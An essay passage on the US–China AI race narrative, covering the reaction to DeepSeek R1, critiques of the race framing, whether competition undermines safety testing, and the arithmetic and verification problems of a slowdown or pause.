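In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned roughly as well as the best model OpenAI then sold. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call. The widely repeated cost of less than $6 million covered only the final training run of an earlier model. Chinese institutions also reacted. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records that the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan in investment and that Chinese AI leaders were later told to avoid travelling to the United States.

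The American reaction to DeepSeek in 2025 resembled the one to Japan in 1981, and people again used the news to support what they already wanted. Supporters of export controls took DeepSeek as a reason to tighten them, while opponents took it as proof that they had failed. The alarm in 2025 was better founded than the earlier one because it was a response to a working product.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at Cambridge University. He argues that the claim that America and China are racing for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. He thinks that almost all its promoters are Western companies and investors, many of whom profit from it, and that the real race to AGI is among American firms. He wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI."

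His case is strong for the Chinese government, whose latest plan emphasises using AI far more than inventing AGI. It is weaker for Chinese companies, since DeepSeek says it is pursuing AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel forced to race if the story is widely believed, which would make the story true. Japan's announcement led other governments to start their own programmes in roughly the same way.

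The story also has political uses. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says there is an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how talk of an arms race led American politicians in both parties to insist that no rule should slow the country's companies. Feigenbaum's warnings in 1983 raised money for research, whereas today's have mostly helped to win lighter regulation. Lighter regulation costs the government nothing at first and is harder to notice than research funding.

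Critics writing in Lawfare object to the race metaphor because competition over AI has no finish line. Rivals copy and distil new methods quickly, so a country that advances faster may also speed up its competitors. That fits China's short lag better than the idea that one side will soon win.

### Does racing make AI less safe?

The worry that competition harms safety is older than the present boom. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) held that a race, whether real or only a story, makes technical precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. A month of extra testing shortens a developer's lead by a month, while others bear part of the risk of an accident, so each developer tests less than all of them together would want.

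In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to accept part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He also repeated the usual objection to restraint, that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of a company that is winning.

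*China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the assumptions behind the fear of handing over the lead: someone will build very powerful AI, whoever builds it first may gain a decisive advantage, and a Chinese victory would probably make the world more authoritarian. From these, supporters of racing conclude that it is justified unless there is an agreement. The essay calls this argument "sloppy" and says that its supporters seldom sound sorry about the conclusion. If powerful AI proves very difficult to control, no one wins by building it first.

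How much a country would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead. If American developers halved their pace for six months while Chinese developers kept theirs, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months. It might shrink less, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models and papers and would have less to learn from. This supports a limited slowdown, but not an open-ended American pause, which would eliminate the lead. It also gives people who want to slow down a reason to favour export controls, which would preserve the lead that a slowdown would reduce.

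A longer pause would need China's agreement and some way to check that both sides kept it. Anthropic called in June for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Next Web. Outsiders can already find very large data centres in satellite images. But the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute at China's Horinger site is nearly four times the lower end, and satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
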